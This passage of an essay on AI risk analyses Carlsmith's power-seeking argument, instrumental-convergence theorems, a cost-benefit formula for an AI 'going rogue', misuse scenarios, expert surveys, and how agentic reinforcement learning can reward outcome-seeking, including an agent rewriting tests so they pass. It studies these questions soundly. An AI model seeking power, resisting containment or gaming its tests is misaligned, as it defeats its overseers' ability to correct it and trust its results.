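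LeCun and Sutton can't easily say that, because each is building a replacement he expects to work. If Byrnes is right to fear these designs more than language models, premise 3 is also more likely to hold for them. A capability-level critic could then estimate a higher total risk than someone who thinks language models will succeed.

Like the capability-level critique, the agency-level critique is about current methods, so a new method could make it obsolete. But if current methods reach high competence first, that will refute the capability-level critique, while the agency-level critique will still apply to the systems that matter at the time.

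The agency-level critique, if correct, also removes the step in the argument that makes misalignment different from other technological accidents. A capable system that wants power would work against attempts to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith accepts that an AI system that doesn't seek power could do a great deal of harm. But it wouldn't resist intervention, and he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened everyone. He writes that if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful, this would be "a substantial source of comfort".

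### Do goals lead to dangerous power-seeking?

It's possible to accept that AI will be both highly capable and goal-directed and still think that catastrophe is very unlikely. The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters were more confident than he was about premises 1, 2 and 3, giving them 80%, 90% and 58%. But they gave premises 4, 5 and 6 only 25%, 5% and 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's. (Multiplying their separate answers gives just 0.2%, which shows how rough this kind of arithmetic is.)

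So these forecasters were much less worried than Carlsmith without relying on either critique. They expected AI systems to become capable planners and people to want such systems. But they doubted that these systems would do enormous damage by seeking power, and especially doubted that humanity would lose control as a result.

Thorstad (2024) gives philosophical reasons for a similar doubt in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He points out that instrumental convergence can mean only that power would help with a wide range of goals, or that a wide range of agents would actually pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that they would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people,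 fairness and the law.

Several researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematical proofs. In one of the best-known results, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. In their example, the agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room contains several states, while shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Of all the possible ways to arrange the rewards among the states, more favour entering a room than shutting down, because a room has more places where a high reward might be. Turner and colleagues conjecture that capable agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

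Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. If they really would, developers have an easy way to keep them harmless. But an intelligent agent might realize that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what such an agent will choose, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

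Counting possible goals also leaves out the people who design the system. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most of those options are immoral, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to pick an immoral one.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares earlier proved that an agent indifferent to some region of the universe will take that region's resources whenever it benefits from doing so. Thorstad finds this plausible but hardly new, and gives the example that he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. The theorem doesn't establish whether AI systems will care as little about people. In the model, that depends on a number for how much the agent values the region where people live, and Thorstad suggests that designers would simply set it high.

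Thorstad's objections to the theorems are strong, but they don't show that capable agents would be safe. The developers of a neural network can't set a number for how much it cares about people. As Carlsmith notes, they search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, and they don't directly control or understand the objectives it ends up with. So we can agree with Thorstad that nobody has proved the danger and still be unsure whether today's training gives systems enough concern for people.

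Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen goals that always picks the option with the best expected outcome by its own standards. He treats one option as giving more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, so survival keeps open whatever would have happened if the agent had died and adds other possibilities. An agent with random goals is therefore at least as likely to choose survival as death.

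However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and two options:

- Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving a 50% chance of each of the other two.
- Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 60%, leaving a 20% chance of each of the other two.

An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others will choose A, because A lets it avoid the bad outcome for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose B, which gives it a 60% chance of that outcome, compared with 50% under A. We can't predict which option an agent will take unless we know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible options by power would let us predict the choice without that knowledge.

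He makes an exception for options that offer absolute or nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to almost any agent, whatever its goals. If AI systems will have a good chance of gaining that much power, we can use instrumental convergence to predict a lot about what they will do. But if they will operate among many other powerful actors, where grabbing power is risky and uses up resources, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting their behavior.

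Carlsmith's later essay reaches a similar conclusion. He admits that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work, because a system can have some reason to seek power without having enough reason to do it. He now compares a system's best way of *going rogue*, which means seeking power in unintended and harmful ways, with its best alternative. In a simplified form, going rogue makes sense for the system only if

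$$pS + (1-p)F > N$$

where $p$ is its chance of success, $S$ is how much it values succeeding (after subtracting anything it would hate to do along the way), $F$ is how much it values the result of failing, and $N$ is how much it values carrying on as intended. Suppose that $S$ is 1 and $F$ is 0. A system that is fairly content already, with $N$ at 0.9, needs more than a 90% chance of success. A system with $N$ at 0.2 will take the risk at anything above 20%.

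A system that could take over the world very easily would have a $p$ close to 1. It would also have so many ways of taking over that it could probably find one it had no objection to. Even a slight preference for power might then be enough for it to try.

Weaker systems have a lower $p$, so under this formula a limit on capability would make premises 4 and 5 less likely as well as premise 1. A capability-level critic who halves premises 1 and 5, for instance, gets a total of 1.3%, the same as someone who accepts both critiques in the earlier table. But this extra reduction also lasts only as long as the limit does, because as systems improve, the chance that they could take power rises, and so does their reason to try.

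### Catastrophe without AI goals

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is better than any human at hacking and persuasion but has no aims. The agency's officers would supply all the planning and strategic awareness. They would choose the targets, decide when to attack and when to lie low, and work out what to do if someone noticed, and the system would carry out each step. If it were capable enough, the officers might seize control of a country or even the world.

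Software doesn't need goals of its own to cause harm. The computer worm Stuxnet, a relatively small-scale example, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site without any understanding of nuclear politics. People spent years planning the attack and gathering intelligence for it. A general-purpose AI system could help with many more kinds of attack than a single piece of malicious software, and once someone has a copy, making more costs almost nothing.

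The agency-level critique offers no protection against this. It doesn't even preserve Carlsmith's reassuring point that people could easily contain a system that doesn't seek power, because the people using the system would try to stop anyone from containing it. A catastrophe of this sort could also come earlier than one caused by misalignment, since it requires advanced capability but no goals in the AI. (There are some advantages in having human opponents. They have to communicate with one another, which may give them away. One person can direct only so many systems at once, and laws can deter people.)

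A lasting limit on capability would help much more with misuse than the agency-level critique would. Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment and misuse each carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and ignore the small chance of both. A capability limit that halved both risks would reduce the combined risk from 10% to 5%. If the agency-level critique halved only the misalignment risk, the combined risk would still be 7.5%. The critique would have to eliminate misalignment risk to match the capability limit.

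Misalignment may remain a risk even if no individual network has goals, as with Drexler's AI services. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several separate systems. One predicts how a plan will affect the company's earnings, and another produces plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for other systems. None of them is trying to maximize the company's earnings, but the combined system is. Its behaviour could meet the conditions for an APS system even if an agency-level critic is right about every network in it.

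Having people check the plans might be a useful safeguard, but Carlsmith expects the pressure Gwern described to lead companies to automate the checking too.

The agency-level critique is also fragile because developers can decide to make it false. Companies have been trying to make their models more capable all along, so any remaining capability limit has withstood their efforts, whereas a lack of goals may remain only because nobody has yet trained hard against it. If customers will pay for systems that pursue objectives over weeks or months, a company can reward its models for doing so, and a description of how last year's models behaved will give little protection. A fundamental capability limit that applied to every affordable method would last much longer and protect against more kinds of harm. But the results of 2026 have made such a limit look less likely, and the agency-level critique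 would still be relevant without one.

### What researchers believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about both kinds of doubt. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Two thirds of the respondents were academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

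The table shows how many respondents agreed with four statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
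| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Some people gave neutral answers, so although 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, fewer than 73% rejected the claim. The statement about tools is stronger than the agency-level critique because it covers all future AI. Someone who thinks today's models have no goals but expects LeCun's or Sutton's designs to have them should disagree with the statement.

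Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. We would expect this pattern if the agency-level critique were the most reassuring doubt.

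But the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about was highly correlated with other beliefs in the survey, which suggests that doubts about capability reassure people too. That belief combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so it was almost certain to have some connection with thinking the risks are overstated. It's also a poor measure of the capability-level critique, because someone might think that existing methods will fail and that a better one is only a few years away.

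Safety researchers, who were by far the most worried group, differed from academics by 1.17 points on whether existing paradigms can produce AGI, but by only 0.52 points on whether future AIs will be tools. If the tool belief were the main thing separating worried people from the rest, we would expect the larger gap to be on the tool question. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so these gaps could easily look different in a larger survey.

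We can't tell from these correlations whether a belief is justified. Some people may have concluded that the risks are overstated because they had good reasons to think AI would remain a tool. Others may have found talk of catastrophe silly and agreed with whichever statements fitted that reaction. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so many of those who expect AI to be a tool have probably never considered one of the main arguments against finding that reassuring. Knowing the argument doesn't make someone right either, since people who find it convincing are more likely to become safety researchers.

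## How agentic reinforcement learning changes what is trained

The best technical argument for capable AI without goals concerns pretraining, which does not reward a model for the effects of its outputs. Since 2024, companies have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the results of its actions. This training began with single answers to mathematics and coding problems and has spread to long tasks that involve tools. How much this undermines the agency-level critique depends on what the new training rewards and on how much of a finished model's behaviour comes from it.

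### From one answer to a whole task

Zhang and colleagues describe the change using *decision processes*, which are mathematical descriptions of something whose actions change its situation. Training on single answers is the smallest possible case. It has one step ($T = 1$), with one state (the prompt, $s_0$), one action (the whole response, $a$) and one score ($r(a)$).

In agentic reinforcement learning, $T$ is greater than 1. At step $t$, the model receives an observation $o_t$ that reveals only part of the world's state $s_t$. The model takes an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. For a coding agent, the state includes every file in the project, the installed software and any undiscovered bugs, while the observation might be forty lines of the file it has just opened. Its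 actions include text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and commands that fetch information or alter something.

The two cases are less distinct than the mathematics suggests. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If the answer earns a reward, training also reinforces the early tokens that led to it, such as those in which the model decides to try a proof by contradiction. So even training on single answers takes some account of consequences. But those consequences stay within the model's own text, whereas in agentic training they involve files, web pages and other programs.

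### Rewarding actions for what they lead to

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase its expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, the probabilities it gives to the possible actions in each situation. A *trajectory*, $\tau$, is the record of every situation the model encountered and every action it took in one episode, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward for that episode. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. $J(\theta)$ is therefore the total reward we should expect per episode from a model with those parameters.

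To increase $J$, the training algorithm follows its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

$\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that most rapidly increases the expression after it. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action the model took at step $t$, given the situation it was in. A language model has only its observations to go on, so in practice $s_t$ is everything in its context so far. For each action in an episode, the algorithm finds the change that would make that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward for the whole episode. The sum $\sum_t$ adds the results over all the steps.

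The formula contains nothing about how the environment works. The probability of a trajectory is

$$P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the $\pi_\theta$ terms depend on the parameters, so the others drop out of the gradient. Developers can therefore train a model in an environment that nobody could describe in equations, as long as they can run it and score the result. The environment still shapes what the model learns, because actions that tend to work out well turn up in episodes with higher rewards.

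Pretraining has almost the same gradient. It is also a sum of terms of the form $\nabla_\theta \log p$, one for each token, but the tokens come from existing text and each term has a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning replaces the existing text with the model's own actions and the weight of 1 with the reward.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and can check a certain file first or skip it. Checking raises its chance of success from 20% to 80%. People check the file 30% of the time in the records of human work that the agent learned from.

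If $p$ is the agent's probability of checking, the average prediction loss is

$$-0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p$ is 0.3. Prediction therefore settles at 30%. The people who checked did much better, but that makes no difference to the loss for this choice.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for fixing the bug and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward at the start is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. The *advantage* of an action is its expected reward minus this average. Checking has an advantage of $0.80 - 0.38 = +0.42$, and skipping has one of $0.20 - 0.38 = -0.18$. (Algorithms usually multiply by the advantage instead of the raw reward, because subtracting the average makes the gradient much less noisy without changing its expected value.) Training makes checking more likely, which raises the average, and the process repeats.

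| Chance of checking | Expected success | Advantage of checking | Advantage of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.38 | +0.42 | −0.18 |
| 60% | 0.56 | +0.24 | −0.36 |
| 90% | 0.74 | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.794 | +0.006 | −0.594 |

Checking has the positive advantage in every row, so training keeps raising the rate of checking towards 100%. Progress slows near the end because the agent rarely skips the file by then, leaving little to correct.

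The agent earned a reward only when the bug was gone, so training reinforced checking the file because it led to that result. Training would also reinforce any other action that raised the score. If the agent could rewrite the test so that it passed 95% of the time, training would reinforce that over checking the file, unless the developers noticed and penalized it.

Real algorithms must estimate the advantages from a limited number of attempts. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular method, *group relative policy optimization*, in which the model tries the same task several times. The method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the attempt gets that score.

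Say the agent makes ten attempts at the bug. Two of the three attempts that check the file succeed, as do two of the seven that skip it. The average reward is 0.4, so each success scores +1.22 and each failure −0.82. The two lucky attempts that skipped the file get the same credit as the two successful ones that checked it. But the scores of all three attempts that checked the file total +1.63, while those of the seven that skipped it total −1.63. Over thousands of tasks, the luck averages out and training makes the useful step more likely.

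None of this proves that the agent checks the file *in order to* fix the bug. If the file were always in the same place and always helped, training would strengthen a blind habit of opening it just as much. That habit earns less reward when the file is sometimes missing or out of date. So whether this kind of training produces goal-directedness rather than just a collection of useful reflexes depends partly on how varied the tasks are.

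### What determines how far this goes

According to a 2026 argument, three factors determine how strongly a language model will come to choose actions for their outcomes: the share of its training that is reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving the tasks require.

The share matters because the two kinds of training can encourage conflicting behavior, as they do with checking the file. Task length matters because an action in a very short task has little time to lead to anything, so the model does best by learning which responses are good in themselves. In a task of several hundred steps, much of an early action's value comes from what it makes possible later. Logging into a server achieves nothing on its own, but it may be the best first move. According to the argument, small habits like this, and the habit of not getting distracted halfway through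 a task, are mild early forms of seeking power and protecting a goal.

The range of tasks a model trains on affects whether the tendency spreads. A model trained only on fixing Python code might learn many tricks specific to Python. If it also trained on booking travel, analysing trial data and running a web shop, it might learn what these tasks share, which is mostly the general skill of identifying and dealing with obstacles. It could then apply that skill to tasks it has never met.

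According to the same argument, pretraining acts as a buffer, so a model can go through a fair amount of reinforcement learning before it becomes dangerously focused on outcomes. One reason is that pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers come first and seem to shape a network more strongly than reinforcement learning does. Another is that playing a decent, helpful character rarely interferes with earning reward. An aversion to hurting people, for example, doesn't make a model worse at mathematics.

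Whether human writing or reinforcement learning affects a model's behavior more may depend on the situation. A conversation with someone whose father has just died resembles a lot of human writing and very few reinforcement learning episodes. The reverse is true of the ninth hour of moving a company's database to new servers.

Some algorithms include a simple buffer of their own, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which Cui and colleagues list among the features of the group method. With a standard penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a single choice is

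$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the action's original probability and $R(a)$ is the average reward that follows it. In the example with the file, a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) would stop checking at about 44%. At $\beta = 0.2$ it would reach 90%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it would reach 99%. So a pull towards human behaviour can hold a model back, but only while it is strong compared with the reward.

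Pretraining plausibly leaves the stronger mark, because it gives feedback on every token, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information for a whole episode. But "check the file first" is only about one bit's worth of advice, and following it doubles the agent's success rate. The point about decent characters also holds only as long as decency doesn't reduce reward. When a model can exploit a flaw in its environment, the honest approach gets less reward, and reinforcement learning will train the model away from it.

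The argument includes no estimate of how much reinforcement learning the buffer can absorb. Its prediction is that companies will exceed that limit, because systems that pursue outcomes are useful for making money and speeding up AI research. A company that holds back may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

### From o1 to thousands of environments

For a long time this kind of training hardly worked on language models, until better pretrained models made it practical. A model that gets each step of its reasoning right 80% of the time will get fifty steps in a row right about once in 70,000 attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same score, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. At 95% per step, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts, which gives training some successes to reinforce.

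OpenAI does not disclose how its models are related, but AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimates that the company began training on automatically graded problems around 2023 or 2024. OpenAI released the first of the resulting models, o1-preview, in September 2024, followed by o1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its method, which let many other groups copy it.

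OpenAI next used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 model, released in April 2025, when to use tools as well as how (OpenAI, 2025). The company reported that it had increased the computing power for training by another factor of ten as it scaled up reinforcement learning, and that performance was still improving. A typical answer still took less than a minute.

Companies don't usually publish how they divide their computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so estimates come from outsiders. A comment on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning used almost as much chip time as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5, both released in the summer of 2025. That would be a large change from when LeCun called reinforcement learning the cherry on the cake. However, reinforcement learning uses the chips less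 efficiently because the model has to generate its attempts token by token. By one estimate, pretraining would still involve about four times as many calculations in the same chip time.

The number of environments has grown too. An environment consists of a task, its tools and files, and a way of scoring the result. Anthropic now has thousands of them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on an essay by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Having so many environments creates more chances for the scoring to reward the wrong thing. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the same report.

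Broadening the range of training tasks is harder than adding more of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. It reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Companies are still trying to extend the training to such work. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher about GPT-5.5, covers how reinforcement learning is moving from checkable rewards to real-world work and the messier question of what users find useful.

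The best public figures on task length measure what models can do, not the tasks they trained on. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released since 2024, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

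The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

A longer horizon makes it easier to train models on longer tasks, because a company can't usefully reward a model for finishing a day's work until the model sometimes does. But a longer horizon doesn't prove that companies train on such tasks, since better pretraining or a better harness could also extend it.

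### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In some comparisons, nearly all of a model's improvement came after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the essay behind the Chinese report, compares models by pretraining loss, which later training doesn't affect. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the figures. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results.

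| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o1 and o3, which underwent large amounts of reinforcement learning, score far higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores lower than o1.

Industry-wide trends are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress from around the time reasoning models appeared, though it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes from the same few months, such as letting models think for longer. One of its four measures, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no tools, conditions that recent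 reinforcement learning hasn't prepared them for.

The blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025. He suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. Others credit the second jump to coding agents that helped with AI research.

These results show that the later training greatly changes what a model does when given a problem, but not that it taught the model to do anything it couldn't do before. Three papers from 2025 suggest that the training mostly didn't add new abilities.

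Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had trained on checkable answers, and let each try the same problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems when given many. Training had made the models more reliable on many problems, but it had also made them stop using approaches that occasionally worked on others. The base models could already have produced the trained models' reasoning.

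Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar improvements without further training. They sampled from a base model in a way that favours responses the model was already likely to produce. This means raising the probability of each complete response to some power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If three responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the fourth power turns these into about 87%, 11% and 2%. Doing this exactly for every possible response is infeasible, so they approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and deciding whether to keep each change. On a single attempt, the results were about as good as those of a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better.

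The third paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, states its main claim in its title. They had a base model write the text and used a reasoning model only to indicate which kind of reasoning step should come next, then pushed the base model's internal activity towards that kind of step. This hybrid recovered very different shares of the reasoning model's advantage depending on whether the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning or by copying a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues likewise found that copying from a stronger model can add new patterns of reasoning.

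However, saying that the base model could already do a task may mean very little in practice. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task once in ten billion attempts on average, so even a billion attempts would probably produce no success. Now suppose a company trains the model on the first step until it succeeds 90% of the time, then adds the second step, and so on. The trained model completes the task about 35% of the time. Strictly speaking, training only made an existing possibility more likely, but the ability is new for anyone who wants the task done.

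A training schedule like this, in which problems get harder as the model improves, is called a *curriculum*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. Yue and colleagues do not rule this out. They found that the six algorithms they tested were far from making the best use of even the base model, and they attribute this shortfall to current methods rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

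The experiments in the 2025 papers involved single answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets information that wasn't in the base model. The papers are therefore good evidence about the kind of training that produced o1 and R1, but much weaker evidence about training on long tasks with tools.

### Pretraining speeds up again

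In the 2026 argument, reinforcement learning's share of training matters as well as its amount, and that share may not keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 at pure prediction. OpenAI's pretraining had made little progress from 2023 to late 2025, so its gains in that period came almost entirely from later training. Prediction began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3.

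OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures on November 22, 2026. They measure how well each of 13 base models predicts a set of OpenAI's own code that it hadn't trained on. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

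In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) thinks the various techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. On this view, the three papers from 2025 are roughly right, and reinforcement learning gives access to abilities that pretraining supplies.

The acceleration may be overstated or temporary. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of improvements at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the new pace won't last.

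The acceleration also doesn't show up in broader measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. On this account, a model can be much better at prediction without being equally far ahead on tests that allow a lot of thinking. Reinforcement learning trains models to use that extra thinking well, which is one of the main things it does.

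The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which stage matters more, but it does show that a company could do more reinforcement learning every year even as reinforcement learning's share of training falls. A thicker buffer would be good news if the 2026 argument is right, although a better predictor also gives the later training more ability to build on.

Policy could push the share the other way. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

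### Where a skill comes from and what directs it

The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds is about where a model's abilities come from, while the agency-level critique depends on what determines how the model uses them. In the file example, the agent had already learned from people to check files, and it did so 30% of the time before reinforcement learning. Training taught it nothing new but made it check more often, because checking led to success.

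So even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, or Pachocki is, the argument from consequence-blindness would still not cover the finished model. Developers can use reinforcement learning to direct what a model does with its capabilities, even if the training adds no new ones.

Where the abilities come from matters more for the capability-level critique. If reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities learned in pretraining, then Byrnes is probably right that language models will struggle to get far beyond human knowledge. If it can build new abilities step by step, as in the curriculum argument, there is much less reason to expect that limit.

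Karan and Du's result does offer agency-level critics some hope. Their sampling method made a base model reason about as well as a model trained with rewards, without rewarding it for the effects of its outputs. If such sampling also worked for long tasks with tools, a company could get much of the same competence without training the model on outcomes. It is far from certain to work there. A base model's most likely response is a reasonable guide to the right answer in mathematics, where a lot of human text contains correct reasoning, but it may be a poor guide to the two-hundredth step of a job that nobody has written down. Companies also have little commercial reason to limit themselves to such methods while training on outcomes keeps producing better agents.

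## How strongly agent-trained models pursue goals, as measured

Rewarding a model for outcomes should push it towards choosing actions for their results, but nobody can tell from the training method alone how strongly a finished model does this. Researchers have to test the model, and a low score could reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of effort. An agent that hands in a poor market report may be bad at research, or it may be good at research and have stopped after two searches, and the report could look exactly the same either way. A lack of ability would support the capability-level critique, whereas a lack of effort would suggest that the agent wasn't really pursuing the goal.

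### Lack of ability or lack of effort

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, which separates it from capability. By this definition, a weak chess engine that makes full use of its abilities is as goal-directed as a strong one that does the same.

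The tests take place in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can without knowing the blocks' heights, which lie between 5 and 10 centimetres. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging $n$ readings divides the typical error by $\sqrt{n}$. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of 25 readings by about 0.2 cm.

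Everitt and colleagues first tested the component skill by itself. They asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the whole task 10,000 times, adding errors like these to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The result is the tower that the model would build if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was the whole job. The score is

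$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]$ is the model's average result, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average result of acting at random, and $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}]$ is the predicted result of using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance.

With five blocks, for example, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm but builds towers that average 16.5 cm. Its score is $1.5 / 2.3$, or about 0.65. A model that measures less accurately and could reach only 16.5 cm, and does, scores 1 for towers of the same average height.

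There were three other tasks:

- *Cognitive effort:* the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. The component skills are thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best one.
- *Plan and execute:* it also has to build the towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one update in five includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
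- *Combined:* it has to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

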